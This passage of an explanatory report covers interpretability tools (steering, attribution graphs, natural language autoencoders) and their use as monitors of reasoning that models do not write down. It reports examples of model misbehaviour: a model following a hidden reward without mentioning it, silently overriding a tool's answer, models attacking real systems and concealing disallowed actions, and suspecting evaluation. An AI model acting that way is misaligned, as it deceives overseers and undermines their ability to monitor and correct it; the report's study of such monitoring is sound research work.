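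The remedy requires only one backward pass per prompt to compute the gradient. Features that Guo and colleagues selected this way also had larger effects on new prompts than features selected by correlation or by the probe's slope. But the gradient describes the effect of small edits, and when the researchers steered with five times a feature's highest natural activation, its prediction was off by more than half the size of the actual effect for most features.

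Steering often uses edits that large, which may be why Jørgensen and Hansen are more optimistic about association. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. Features chosen only for how well their activity matched a tag were surprisingly good at making the model write about that subject. When they also filtered features by Arad and colleagues' output score and set a separate strength for each one, steering came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on the AxBench benchmark, but still did worse than prompting. Bringing up a subject somewhere in a text is easier than changing the probability of one answer by a predicted amount, so the two studies can both be right.

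### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph traces one prediction back through the layers, using a cross-layer dictionary and gradients. Anthropic researchers described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and Lindsey and colleagues used it to find that features for "Texas" and "say a capital" contributed to the prediction "Austin".

For each prompt, the researchers build the simplified copy described earlier. They replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and fix the attention weights, normalisation divisors and transcoder errors at their values from the original run. The copy gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

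Holding the weights and divisors constant makes everything between one feature and the next linear. The input to feature $t$ is therefore a sum over the earlier features $s$, the errors and the token embeddings, apart from a constant:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

$a_s$ is the strength of $s$ in this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, including those through attention heads. If "Dallas" has a strength of 2 and the routes to "Texas" add up to 1.5, the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" has a weight of 3. The researchers then delete the arrows that matter least to the output.

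The graph leaves out whatever the method holds fixed. It can show that information about Dallas reached the last token, but not why a head attended to "Dallas", and for some prompts that is the interesting part. Kamath and colleagues developed their method of splitting attention scores into pairs of features to help explain this. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even if the answer depended on some other component keeping them inactive.

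The errors also limit what the graph can explain. Without them added back, the largest copy in *Circuit Tracing* predicted the same token as the original model only about half the time. The full graph includes the errors as separate sources, so an arrow from an error marks a point where the explanation stops.

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of prompts, and even those graphs covered only a small part of what the model did. Published examples are good evidence that a model can reach an answer in separate steps, but because they come from that quarter, they are much weaker evidence of how often it does.

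### Vectors translated into sentences

Someone has to label the features in a dictionary or a graph, but natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations directly in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for three Claude models, each at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

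An NLA consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single vector $h$ in place of a token in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. Ordinary gradients can train the reconstructor, but they can't pass through a written text, so the verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same vector and becomes more likely to write those that led to better reconstructions. Copies of the model have never met such a vector in place of a token and at first write nonsense. The researchers therefore begin by training the verbaliser to produce summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text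 up to the token in question. At that stage the descriptions explain 30–40% of the variance of the vectors, and after the main training they explain 60–80%.

This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even in plain language. The two networks could develop a private code that conveys content through, for example, the order of the sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

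The descriptions were then checked against information that was already known. A grader that read only the descriptions could recover facts such as a user's occupation, and it became more accurate as training went on, though some gains were small (from 83% to 86% on one classification task). The descriptions also mostly agreed with the features a sparse autoencoder found in the same vectors.

Individual claims were much less reliable. When the researchers compared the descriptions with the original text, they found frequent false statements about it, and training did not make these less frequent. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. The verbaliser is a language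 model, so it can fill in what usually goes with a vector, much as a tuned lens can find a prediction that the model hasn't made yet.

The strongest check edits a description and tests whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers run the original and the edited text through the reconstructor, take the difference $d$ between the two vectors, and add it to the model's own vector at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

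$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

For the carrot couplet, researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description at the line break. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" only about half the time. Because the edit contained the new rhyme words, it could have worked by directly making those words more likely.

Another edit avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of the vector at one token of the system prompt. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't specify odd numbers. The vector at that token therefore held information about the reward, and later computation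 used that information.

Each NLA covers a single layer, so it shows what is present at that layer but not how it got there. Comparing layers would require several NLAs, and their descriptions could differ because the NLAs were trained separately, as can happen with separately trained feature dictionaries.

### Reading reasoning that a model does not write down

Interest in these tools has grown because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into parts. The team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change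 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

One reason is that written reasoning may become a less useful source of evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what led to this. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translation into text has worked well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs. The team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, likewise warns that the strengths and limits of many monitoring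 techniques are poorly understood.

Such readings are most useful for suggesting what to look for. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, in one case before the user had mentioned vodka, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

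In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used its own answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this by showing that an "ends in 91" feature from the original question outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

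Claims about what a model believes are harder to confirm because there is no original text to compare them with. To test whether NLAs detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being evaluated, the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. References to testing in the NLAs' output were more common in evaluations than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. This supports the measure on average but doesn't establish what the model believed in any one conversation.

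A single reading is even weaker evidence when the behaviour is rare. The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. Suppose a monitor for hidden misconduct flagged harmless transcripts at the same 4% rate, caught 90% of the bad ones, and one transcript in a thousand was bad. Among 100,000 transcripts, it would flag 90 bad ones and 3,996 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct. The monitor could still save investigators much of the reading, as long as they checked each warning by other means. A transcript without a warning could still be bad, because the descriptions leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained and cover only one layer of the model.
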